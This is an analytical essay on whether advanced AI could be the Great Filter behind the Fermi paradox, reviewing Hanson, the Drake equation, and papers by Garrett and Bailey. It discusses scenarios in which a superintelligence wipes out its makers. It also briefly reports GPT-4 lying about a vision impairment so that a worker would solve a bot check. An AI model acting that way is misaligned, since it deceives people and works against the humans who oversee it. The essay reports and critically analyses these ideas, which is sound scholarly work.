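# AI as the Great Filter and the Expectation of AGI Soon: Who Believes It and How the Belief Spread

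## What is the Great Filter, and what does it have to do with AGI?

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that dead matter gives rise to life that expands visibly through space. The name comes from *The Great Filter* (1996, last revised 1998), an essay in which the economist Robin Hanson tried to explain why astronomers see no trace of other civilisations. Some later writers have proposed that the filter is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which civilisations learn to build and which destroys them before they can spread. Many more people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, within years or decades, and some of them fear that it will end humanity. The expectation of AGI draws mostly on progress in AI research rather than on the astronomy and evolutionary biology behind the belief about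 other civilisations.

### The Fermi paradox

Hanson's essay offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, which *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) describes as a conflict between a high prior probability of intelligent life elsewhere and the apparently lifeless universe we observe. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reviewed the recollections of people at the table and concluded that Fermi doubted whether anyone could travel between the stars. One of them, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that such travel might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations do not last long enough to achieve it.

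In 1975 Michael Hart made the argument that now carries Fermi's name. He wrote that intelligent beings elsewhere in the galaxy would have colonised it, that they are not here, and that they therefore do not exist. *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) recounts his estimate that a civilisation's probes, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, could spread throughout the galaxy in 650,000 years, or 2 million at most. In 1980 Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating machines of roughly human intelligence, and estimated that they would take up to 300 million years. Even that is much shorter than the billions of years that life on Earth took to produce a technological species.

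Gray objects that Hart must assume that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that their settlements would last. He adds that radio searches have covered only a small part of the spectrum. In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), the astronomer Milan Ćirković finds these objections unpersuasive and holds that the problem remains, whatever it is called. Hanson had already defended most of Hart's assumptions.

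### Hanson's argument

Hanson's first premise is that life colonises. Species on Earth have moved into every niche they could reach, and human societies have done much the same. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, other peoples explored instead. A civilisation can expand even if only a few of its members want to, and the descendants of those colonists come to outnumber the people who stayed at home. As long as a species remains internally competitive, Hanson expects some of its members to try to settle other stars once they have the means. He also expects them to change what they settle, for instance by surrounding a star with solar collectors that visibly alter its light.

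The second premise is the observation that nobody has rebuilt the asteroid belt or taken Jupiter apart, and that astronomers explain the nearby stars and other galaxies well with ordinary physical processes that don't involve life.

It follows that almost nothing that starts on the path from dead matter to visible expansion ever completes it. Hanson divides the path into nine steps, and warns that the list is incomplete:

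1. the right star system, including organic material;
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA;
3. simple single-cell life;
4. complex single-cell life;
5. reproduction by sex;
6. organisms made of many cells;
7. large-brained animals that use tools;
8. humanity's present stage;
9. a "colonization explosion".

Hanson argues that at least one step must be far less probable than it looks. Biologists can plausibly explain how each past step happened, and technological optimists can plausibly explain how humanity will reach the ninth, but these explanations cannot all be right.

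In a technical appendix, he estimates how improbable the whole path must be. To simplify his calculation, suppose the visible universe holds about 10²² stars, each with the same small probability *p* of producing an expansion we would have noticed by now. The expected number of such expansions is 10²² × *p*. Since we see none, that number is probably not much more than one, so *p* is probably not much more than 10⁻²².

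This is also why our prospects are worse if civilisations like ours arise easily. Let *q* be the probability that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and *r* the probability that such a civilisation goes on to expand, so that *p* = *q* × *r*. Nobody knows *q*, so the values here are only illustrative. If one star in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation like ours, about one such civilisation in a hundred could expand without contradicting what we see. If one star in a million does, *r* can be no more than about one in 10¹⁶, and humanity's chance of colonising space is practically nil. If *q* is as low as 10⁻²², what we see places no limit on *r*. Hanson therefore concludes that a signal from extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, and worse news the nearer its source.

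### Early and late filters

A Great Filter is called early if it lies mostly before humanity's present stage and late if it lies mostly after it. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) illustrated the distinction with Mars. If life arose there independently of life on Earth, then the origin of life is probably easy, which would rule out one of the best candidates for an early filter. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse news, because they would rule out several more. Bostrom therefore hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. He also noted that the filter may lie partly behind us and partly ahead, so even a very lucky past would not guarantee our survival.

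We can infer little about how often intelligence evolves from the fact that it evolved on Earth, because any observer, in a crowded universe or a nearly empty one, will look back on a planet where it did. To place the filter, Bostrom instead looks for transitions in the history of life on Earth that happened only once and took very long after their preconditions were in place. The transition from simple to complex cells, which took some 1.8 billion years, fits both criteria.

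Yet the length of a delay is a poor guide to how improbable a step was, because humans can study only a history in which the steps succeeded. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error, when the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person nearly always fails. When all five locks do open within the hour, the last three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third.

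Hanson leaned towards an early filter. He estimated about nine hard biological steps and added two more: finding the right kind of planet and star, and humanity avoiding self-destruction. Eleven steps with an average chance of one in a hundred would yield the required probability of 10⁻²². He thought most of the improbability probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, which he believed we understand least.

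Biologists still disagree about which steps were hard. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, neither of which Hanson lists as a separate step. They also describe a rival model by Mills and colleagues, in which no step was intrinsically hard and humans appeared when they did because Earth became habitable in stages. If that model is right, Hanson's reasoning implies that more of the filter lies in the future, unless planets with such a history are extremely rare.

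A late filter must destroy virtually all advanced civilisations. Bostrom points out that a danger could therefore be quite likely to destroy humanity and still not qualify. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are ruled out because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. A better candidate would be a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and that then destroys nearly all of them.

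### The Drake equation

Astronomers often discuss the same chain of events through a formula that Frank Drake wrote in 1961, as the agenda for a small meeting at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia. It estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals we could detect now:

N = R∗ × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f꜀ × L

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R∗ | new suitable stars per year |
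| fₚ | fraction of those stars with planets |
| nₑ | planets per system with an environment suitable for life |
| fₗ | fraction of suitable planets on which life appears |
| fᵢ | fraction of those on which intelligence emerges |
| f꜀ | fraction of intelligent species that produce detectable signs |
| L | average number of years for which they go on producing them |

The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* compares the formula to calculating a university's enrolment by multiplying the number of students who enter each year by the number of years they stay. The first six factors give the yearly intake of new civilisations, and *L* is the length of stay. Attendees at the 1961 meeting guessed an intake of about one a year. At that rate, a lifetime of 10,000 years gives *N* = 10,000, which was Drake's estimate, and a lifetime of 200 years gives *N* = 200. Astronomers have since measured the factors for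 stars and planets much better, but those for life, intelligence and longevity remain guesswork, and published estimates of *N* range from one to several million.

Most candidates for an early filter correspond to a very small fₗ or fᵢ, and self-destruction corresponds to a short *L*. A short *L* does not by itself supply a Great Filter, because *N* counts only the civilisations that exist at one time, and Hanson's argument concerns every civilisation there has ever been. If one civilisation arose each year, a billion would have arisen in the past billion years. If 99% of them had destroyed themselves, ten million would have survived, any of which might have expanded. Sandberg and colleagues likewise write that the self-destruction of only 99% of civilisations would do little to resolve the paradox.

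### Where AI enters the argument

Hanson's essay includes AI among the possible colonists of space. He thought that within a few centuries people might be able to launch self-reproducing machine intelligences, each weighing less than a kilogram, at high speed towards other stars. The disasters he discusses are chiefly nuclear war, ecological collapse and physics experiments that go wrong. If anything, machine intelligence could help a species survive one of these, since he remarks that ecological collapse could act as a filter only if it came before a species had learned to outgrow its biology, for example through such machines.

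Ten years later Bostrom thought civilisations would most likely colonise space with self-replicating probes controlled by AI, but he also listed superintelligent AI with destructive goals among the possible catastrophes. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong now names surviving the creation of AGI as one hard step that may still lie ahead. The astronomer Michael Garrett goes further and proposes that AI may be what ends civilisations before they settle a second planet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that an advanced AI industry could hardly avoid sending out probes of its own.

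Four terms recur in these debates, and people sometimes use them differently. The meaning of AGI varies most. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% using tests that psychologists developed for people. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human ability is itself too specialised to be a measure of generality. A forecast of AGI means little without the forecaster's definition, because the definition affects which systems qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that systems researchers tested in 2025 had wide knowledge but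 fell short of the well-educated adult, because that definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities and their long-term memory was poor.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains, so a system could count as AGI without being superintelligent. Misaligned AI, called "unfriendly AI" in older texts, pursues goals that its makers did not intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's 2008 wording instead refers to the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could be read to include machines.

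### Three separate claims

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that popular accounts tend to run together:

- AI destroys nearly every civilisation that builds it.
- AI may destroy our civilisation.
- AGI will arrive soon.

A researcher can fear AI without believing that it is the Great Filter. Suppose she gives it a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. If the same odds held for other civilisations, four in five would survive, and she would still have to explain why we see none of them. Believing that AI is the Great Filter without fearing it is much harder to defend. If AI destroys nearly every civilisation, then, as Bostrom says of late filters in general, we have no reason to think we will be luckier than the rest.

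An astronomer could believe that AI ends nearly all civilisations without expecting AGI before 2300. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a delay of three centuries does not affect the argument.

When AGI will arrive is also a separate question from how dangerous it will be. An engineer may expect AGI within five years and be confident that people will keep it under control, while a colleague thinks it is a century away and likely to kill everyone when it comes.

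## Who has argued that AI is the Great Filter, and on what grounds?

Mark Bailey and Michael Garrett have each written a paper proposing that AI may destroy nearly every civilisation that builds it. Bailey, a data scientist who chairs a department at National Intelligence University in the United States, wrote for people who work in intelligence. Garrett is a radio astronomer who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics at the University of Manchester and takes part in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Both call AI a candidate for the Great Filter, but neither claims to have shown that it is one.

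### Garrett's premises

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they develop AI and then superintelligence early in their technical history. He does not argue for the first assumption, although it sets aside every early filter.

His next premise is that AI advances faster than space settlement. Progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, and a capable system might improve itself. Settling another planet takes a great deal of energy, materials that can withstand harsh conditions, and answers to unsolved medical and political problems. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away, and a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth many decades or even centuries away. He expects other civilizations to face the same mismatch,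 though humanity is his only example. He also expects AI to be a key tool in solving the problems of space travel, which would narrow the gap.

Garrett then describes two ways in which AI could end a civilisation. In the first, rival groups turn AI into a weapon before it becomes superintelligent. Automated decisions escalate a conflict faster and further than anyone intended, and the resulting nuclear war destroys both people and machines. In the second, a superintelligence no longer needs the species that made it and treats that species as a nuisance that uses up energy and space. It might wipe the species out, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett considers whether people could save themselves by merging with the machines through brain-computer interfaces, but he thinks this unlikely because a superintelligence would gain little from bodies that need constant maintenance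 and soon decline.

The disaster must also come while the civilisation still lives on one planet. A species with several worlds could learn from losing one, and it could test dangerous systems at a remote outpost. But distance protects better against a nuclear war than against a superintelligence. Garrett himself writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space exploration. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected that superintelligent machines would reach any space colony before humans did.

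### Garrett's estimate

From these premises Garrett concludes that a civilisation communicates by radio for only 100 to 200 years. This is *L* in the Drake equation. He does not measure it or derive it from data. It follows from his assumption that AI strikes before the civilisation can settle a second planet. He sets the three astronomical factors at about 0.1 when multiplied together, and the three factors for life, intelligence and technology at another 0.1:

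N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

With *L* between 100 and 200 years, *N* is between 1 and 2. Since *N* includes humanity, we should expect at most about one other civilisation in the galaxy. Radio telescopes observe only a small patch of sky at a time, so Garrett is not surprised that they have found nobody. He suggests that SETI researchers consider instruments that can watch the whole sky.

The result depends heavily on the second 0.1. Garrett calls it a highly optimistic value of the kind astronomers often assume, and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The table compares his value with an arbitrary low value, 10⁻¹².

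| Factors for life, intelligence and technology, multiplied together | L (years) | N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 |

If the optimistic value is right and civilisations last a million years, the galaxy should contain 10,000 of them, and we need an explanation such as Garrett's for their silence. If the low value is right, the galaxy produces one civilisation every ten trillion years on average. We would then expect to hear nothing however long civilisations last, and we would not need a late filter to explain the silence.

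The optimistic value also makes Garrett's filter harder to believe. At a rate of 0.01 a year, a new civilisation appears every century, or ten million in the past billion years. If only one in a thousand had survived AI, ten thousand civilisations could have spread through the galaxy.

Astronomers see no civilisations spanning many stars or whole galaxies, and Garrett takes this as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. But a superintelligence that had killed its makers could still spread across the galaxy, so his conclusion refers to the end of both the biological and the post-biological civilisation. Nuclear war would explain the loss of both, while the engineered virus would explain only the loss of the makers.

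In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Garrett bases his argument on war. He imagines countries handing military power to competing autonomous systems, which then destroy the whole civilisation, including themselves. He also shortens *L* to less than 100 years. He counts from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to about 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive. With *L* at 80 years, his formula gives an *N* of 0.8.

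Both versions end with a call to regulate AI and to settle other planets sooner. In the paper, Garrett doubts that regulation will work. He expects some countries to bend any shared rules to gain an advantage, and AI to advance faster than the rules can be updated.

### Bailey's process of elimination

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) arrives at AI by ruling out other explanations. He begins with the Copernican principle that we should treat Earth as a typical planet of its kind unless we have evidence that it is special. He argues that an early filter violates this principle because it makes Earth a rare exception, so he prefers to suppose that some event usually stops life before it can spread. But he also calls these two versions of the hypothesis logically equivalent, and if they are, the principle cannot count against only one of them.

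A more serious difficulty is Bostrom's point that every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth is not a random sample. Astronomers have found enough Earth-like planets to show that they are common, but not how often life begins on them.

Bailey also argues that natural disasters are less likely to be the filter, based on a bias in the geological record. Geologists cannot find evidence on Earth of a catastrophe that would have prevented humans from existing, so the record of past asteroid impacts makes sterilising ones look rarer than they are. But a higher true rate would seem to make natural disasters more likely to be the filter. A 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supports his conclusion better. They put the annual chance of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. But this estimate covers only humans,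 and a natural filter could have acted at any point in the billions of years before they evolved.

He also doubts that the origin of life was the hard step. He argues that physics favours the emergence of life under the right conditions, and that microbes on Earth thrive in places biologists once thought uninhabitable.

The remaining candidates are disasters that intelligent beings bring on themselves. Bailey sets climate change aside because he thinks a filter must strike with little or no warning, and climate change is slow enough for a technological species to respond. He thinks nuclear weapons are an unlikely filter because they are difficult to build, their owners fear retaliation, and humanity has already survived the Cold War. In citing the Cold War, he takes survival as a sign of safety, which is the mistake he warned against when discussing asteroids.

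He now considers technologies that are harder to control, and settles on AI. Bailey stresses that nobody can fully explain what deep-learning systems do. One of his examples is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that, during safety testing before its release, persuaded a hired worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. It did so by claiming to have a vision impairment. He expects later systems to pursue goals of their own more effectively, and he borrows three arguments from writers on AI risk to explain why that would be dangerous:

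- The "second species argument", which he takes from Richard Ngo, treats advanced AI as another intelligent species on the same planet. Bailey compares its arrival with the meeting of modern humans and Neanderthals, which the Neanderthals did not survive.
- Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so we cannot count on a very intelligent system to want what we want.
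- Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same things useful, including their own survival, more resources and greater intelligence. Bailey expects this to bring AI into conflict with people.

These are reasons to think that AI may destroy our civilisation. To be the Great Filter, it would have to destroy virtually all civilisations, and Bailey acknowledges that there is no astrobiological evidence for this. His process of elimination is also incomplete, because he does not consider engineered diseases, nanotechnological weapons, physics experiments or a permanent global dictatorship, all of which Bostrom's 2008 essay lists as existential risks.

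Near the end, Bailey suggests that the filter may be an alien AI that has outlived its makers and now travels through space, killing any biological competitors that reveal themselves. This version requires only one civilisation to have built such a machine. He concludes that signalling our presence may be unwise. He also recommends a global moratorium on some kinds of AI research, and wants American intelligence agencies to study the risk with their allies. He thought the matter urgent partly because the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was then 2032.

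### Bailey's Doomsday calculation

Bailey also uses the Doomsday argument, which he credits to the philosopher John Leslie, to suggest that the filter may still lie ahead. Its premise is that your place in the birth order of everyone who will ever live can be treated as a random draw. If very many people were still to be born, your place would be surprisingly early, and this counts as evidence that fewer will be.

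Bailey supposes that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. He compares a future in which a catastrophe limits the total to 100 billion people with one in which humanity expands into space and the total reaches 10¹⁸. He gives each future a probability of 0.5 before considering your birth rank.

If the total is 100 billion, the chance of being among the first 60 billion is 0.6. If it is 10¹⁸, the chance is 60 billion divided by 10¹⁸, or 6 × 10⁻⁸. Bailey's formula divides by 10¹⁴ instead and gives 0.0006. He then uses Bayes' theorem to find the probability of expansion:

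(0.0006 × 0.5) / (0.0006 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.001

With the figure of 10¹⁸ from his text, the answer is about 10⁻⁷. The slip weakens his case, since the correct sum makes expansion ten thousand times less likely than he says. The answer also depends heavily on how large a future one imagines. Bailey notes that philosophers disagree about who should count as an observer in such arguments. Even if the Doomsday argument succeeds, it gives no indication of what will end humanity, so it is no more evidence for AI than for any other cause.

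### Other writers who link AI with the Fermi paradox

In 2008 Bostrom listed AI as one of eight existential risks and left open which technology might be a late filter.

Garrett credits Bailey and the computer scientist Michael Bennett with proposing AI as a filter before him. This is a loose reading of Bennett's work. *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (Bennett 2021) suggests that alien civilisations may be sending compressed messages that we do not notice. Compression saves space by removing patterns from a message, so a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it. Bennett expects a superintelligent AI to form similarly compressed representations of the world, which would make the reasons for its actions hard for people to understand. He thinks its makers might have to impair it deliberately to control it. He mentions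 the destruction of humanity only in passing, and does not propose that AI destroys civilisations in general.

De Visscher's *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), which Garrett also cites, attributes the silence to AI that survives. In most of its simulations of the Drake equation, AI came to dominate the Milky Way. The paper suggests that such machines would spread quickly and probably ignore biological species, seeing them as neither a threat nor a resource. It describes this part of the argument as "speculative at best".

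### Press coverage

Bailey's paper reached the press within days. On 10 May, Cowing (2023) posted its summary on Astrobiology.com as *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, and two days later the Independent published *Disturbing research warns AI may be 'Great Filter'* (Sankaran, 2023). Sankaran noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, but quoted no scientist other than Bailey. Sankaran also presented the second species argument as Bailey's own, although Bailey had cited Ngo for it.

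Garrett's paper appeared in the June 2024 volume of *Acta Astronautica*, a peer-reviewed journal. ScienceAlert reported on it, and Slashdot, a technology news site, shared that report. The Debrief called the idea a "controversial new theory" and a "chilling warning". On 16 May, EarthSky republished an article that Garrett had written about the argument for The Conversation. In it, he said he had used optimistic versions of the Drake equation but did not mention the much lower values that biologists suggest.

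Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel and SETI, examined the paper more critically in October. Its host asked why astronomers see no trace of the machines that might outlive their makers. He also thought Garrett was too pessimistic in saying that every technical civilisation will probably misjudge the effects of AI, because that view depends so heavily on our own outlook. He described himself as cautiously optimistic and hoped AI might help to solve interstellar propulsion.

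### Do the proponents form a community?

Bailey's and Garrett's papers show little sign of a connection between the two men. They work in different fields and at different institutions, and their acknowledgements do not overlap. Garrett's manuscript carries what appears to be a paper number from the 2023 International Astronautical Congress. Bennett, whom Garrett counts as a predecessor, presented his work at a 2021 conference on AGI in Palo Alto. Garrett cites both Bailey and Bennett, but Bailey does not cite Bennett.

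Bailey and Garrett both draw on work from the AI-risk community. Both cite Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Bailey also cites Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, while Garrett cites a survey of catastrophic AI risks by Hendrycks and colleagues on how a superintelligence might kill its makers. Each took an existing argument about the danger AI poses to humanity and extended it to other civilisations.

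Not every paper that cites Garrett supports his argument. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites his paper in discussing superintelligence as a possible filter, but points out that a filter cannot explain the Fermi paradox if it comes after the invention of self-replicating probes, because a civilisation could already have sent them out by then.

Years before either paper appeared, a commenter on LessWrong wrote that they had seen many refutations of a related argument, that the Fermi paradox should make us expect dangerous AI. The commenter had assumed that the argument had supporters but, when asked to name some, could not find any. Another commenter noted that the writer George Dvorsky and a Wikipedia article had both offered machine intelligence as a possible solution to the paradox. That is a weaker position, because a person can list AI among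 the possible solutions without becoming more worried about it. Bailey has since come closer to the argument that the first commenter had looked for, by urging intelligence agencies to judge the danger of AI in light of the Great Filter.

The idea has not become popular on LessWrong. Gregory Lewis argued against it in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, and two later posts that link to his have titles presenting AI as a solution to the Fermi paradox. The 2016 post has a score of 3 and the 2023 post has 5, compared with 33 for a 2014 post called *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*.

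## Does the absence of visible aliens show that AI destroys civilisations?

An AI that killed its makers could still mine asteroids, surround its star with solar collectors and send probes to other stars. An AI that spread like this would have got past the Great Filter. This is the main objection to the idea that AI is the filter, and it is more than a decade older than Bailey's and Garrett's papers.

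### The missing machines

Katja Grace raised the objection in 2010, around the time she finished an undergraduate thesis at the Australian National University that dealt with the filter. Hanson (2010) relayed it in *Beware Future Filters*. He expected many readers to name unfriendly AI as the coming disaster, but he wrote that a powerful AI that visibly changed the universe could not be part of a future filter, because "we'd see the paperclips out there". The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips.

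The same reasoning rules out fast-spreading nanomachines and descendants whose values drift away from ours as candidates. Hanson was left with slow-spreading nanomachines, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change, a totalitarian order that ends growth, and hostile aliens. He found each of them unlikely, but even a small late filter would matter. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars and no visible civilisation, so the whole filter amounts to a factor of at least 10²⁰. If a tenth of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, lies ahead of us, we face a factor of 100, and humanity has less than a 1% chance of expanding. Hanson still leaned towards an early filter, but he was not willing to risk humanity's future on that view.

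Gregory Lewis developed the point in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which was on LessWrong by the end of 2012 and which he put on his own website in 2015 as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. He argued that if AIs regularly destroyed civilisations like ours, we should either see those AIs spreading or not be here, because they would have taken our planet too. On LessWrong, one commenter replied that people around the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with the danger of AI, had always believed that misaligned AI makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. A commenter also suspected critics of assuming that people who fear AI must endorse any argument that makes it look more threatening.

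Astronomers have looked for the kind of expansion Grace and Lewis had in mind. The G-HAT survey searched infrared data from the WISE satellite for galaxies in which somebody had captured much of the starlight and released it as heat. It found no obvious case, as Sergey Ivliev recounts in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. That is good evidence against AIs that exploit whole galaxies, but it does not rule out AIs that use little energy.

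### How improbable is the silence?

The strength of the objection depends on how many civilisations there have been and how often a destructive AI expands. Suppose that *n* civilisations arose before ours, near enough for us to see what became of them. AI destroys each one with probability *d*, and that AI then expands visibly with probability *v*. Suppose also that every other outcome is invisible and that what happens to one civilisation has no bearing on the others. Each civilisation then produces a visible AI with probability *dv*, and the chance that we see nothing is

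(1 − dv)ⁿ

The table gives approximate values for *d* = 0.5, so that AI destroys half of all civilisations.

| Earlier civilisations (n) | v = 0.9 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁵⁹⁶ | 10⁻²²³ | 10⁻²² |

If there are 100 civilisations and destructive AIs usually expand, silence is practically impossible. If only one destructive AI in a hundred expands, silence is more likely than not. With 10,000 civilisations, silence is very unlikely even at that lower rate. With the ten million civilisations that Garrett's optimistic rate implies, *dv* would have to be about one in 14 million for an even chance of silence.

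The formula is generous to the idea of AI as the filter, because it treats every survivor as invisible. A civilisation that keeps its AI under control may expand too. If it does so visibly with probability *s*, the chance of seeing nothing becomes

(1 − dv − (1 − d)s)ⁿ

When *v* and *s* are equal, this reduces to (1 − v)ⁿ, which does not depend on *d*. The silence is then evidence about how often anyone expands, but not about how often AI destroys civilisations.

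The absence of visible aliens is evidence that AI destroys civilisations only if an AI that has killed its makers is less likely to expand than a civilisation that has survived. Suppose there are ten civilisations, and the chance of visible expansion is 0.01 for an AI that has killed its makers (*v*) and 0.05 for a civilisation that has survived (*s*). The chance of seeing no aliens is then 0.62 if AI destroys a tenth of civilisations and 0.87 if it destroys nine-tenths, so seeing none is mild evidence that AI is deadly. Swapping the values of *v* and *s* swaps the two results, and seeing none becomes mild evidence that AI is safe. Bailey does not argue that deadly AIs are less likely to expand, and Garrett ensures it by assuming that the machines perish too.

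### Two fears that work against each other

Lewis noticed that his objection also implies that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should fear an expanding AI. A late filter means that many civilisations reached our stage and none of them produced one. If you are confident that an expanding AI is the main danger, you should conclude that few civilisations ever reached our stage, which puts most of the filter behind us.

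Lewis gave an example in which the filter is early and AI is still dangerous. In it, a planet has a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life has a one in ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter extended the corollary to friendly AI, which should also spread. On that view, a late filter implies that most civilisations die before they build any superintelligence.

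James Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, similarly treats the Great Filter and unfriendly AGI as anti-correlated risks. He considers what we should believe if we have evidence for both but know that at most one of them threatens us. Using Bayesian models, he finds that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence for both than if it has such evidence for only one.

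This sounds paradoxical, but a simple model with invented numbers (not Miller's own) shows how it can happen. Suppose we start with a 20% chance of doom from a late filter, a 20% chance of doom from AI, and a 60% chance of neither. Suppose also that our methods of judging these dangers are 80% likely to be sound, meaning that they raise an alarm exactly when a danger is real. If they are unsound, each alarm goes off half the time, whatever the truth. If only the AI alarm goes off, the chance that we are safe from both dangers falls to 14%. If both go off, our methods must be unsound, because at most one of the dangers is real. The alarms are then uninformative, so the chance of safety returns to 60%.

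Miller says "possibly" because the good news comes entirely from the doubt about the methods. If the evidence for each danger is instead independent, the three possibilities start out equally likely, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of its own danger by ten, then evidence for one danger leaves a 1 in 12 chance of safety, and evidence for both leaves 1 in 21.

### Could AI stay at home?

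Anyone who still argues that AI is the filter has to explain why *v* should be tiny. One possible explanation is that a destructive AI might have limited goals. A commenter on LessWrong imagined a system instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate the pleasure centres in everyone's brain, work out how to blow up the Sun, and then shut itself down because its task was complete.

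The answer was that an AI which maximises its probability of success can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. If probes take few resources to build, it will send some out to make sure the Sun stays destroyed and no aliens restore it. Matter and energy are also useful for almost any goal, so designers who wanted an AI not to acquire them would have to build in a penalty for doing so. An AI that kills everyone and then leaves the stars untouched would therefore probably be the result of a failed attempt to build a safe AI.

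Such failures may well happen, but the filter requires them to happen nearly every time. Suppose that each civilisation has a 25% chance of ending without leaving anything visible. That is quite plausible for one civilisation, but the chance that ten independent civilisations all end this way is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The chance for all ten stays at 25% only if that figure is our confidence in a general law that holds for every civilisation or for none. A physical limit on travel between the stars could be such a law, but a programmer's choice of goals could not, because it would differ from one AI to the next.

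In Garrett's version, AI and its makers perish together. This could happen through war, or if an AI killed its makers while it still depended on their power stations and chip factories. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", which he defines as the ability to maintain and extend industry beyond the home planet with little biological intervention. An AI could presumably run factories on its own planet without help sooner than that. It would also have a strong reason to wait until it no longer needed its makers before killing them, so although some AIs might cause their own extinction by mistake, it is hard to see why virtually all of them would.

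AI could also act as a filter, and so explain the absence of visible aliens, without destroying any civilisation. In a 2026 article that Ivliev summarises and disputes, Sergey Popov argues that civilisations become too complex for their members to manage and delegate large decisions to AI. If the wish to settle the galaxy comes mainly from prestige or romance, a rational AI would see no reason to act on it.

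Ivliev accepts that AI may have no interest in prestige, but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilisation that values its survival or its knowledge has reason to keep copies elsewhere, in case a catastrophe strikes its home system. He writes the condition as

pV > c

where *p* is the probability of such a catastrophe per billion years, *V* is the value the civilisation places on its own survival and heritage, and *c* is the cost of sending out copies. The formula is only schematic, because he measures *c* as a share of the civilisation's energy budget and gives *V* no unit. His estimate of the cost is more informative. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in Earth's orbit could gather in a matter of hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would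 supply a probe for every star system within 100 light-years.

Ivliev's position is easier to defend than Popov's, because it needs only a few AIs to accept this bargain, while Popov's needs nearly all of them to decline it. But Ivliev also expects the expansion to be quiet, with small probes that hibernate, communicate rarely and give off little heat. Telescopes would miss them, which brings back some of the doubt about how much we should expect to see. He answers that old probes should by now have reached the Solar System or its neighbourhood, and concludes that their makers probably never existed within reach of us. But he also says that searches for alien artefacts remain underdeveloped, so the fact that none have been found is weak evidence. It is also unclear why an AI that had fought its makers for resources would spread as discreetly as one built to preserve its makers.

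### Could AI arrive too fast to be seen?

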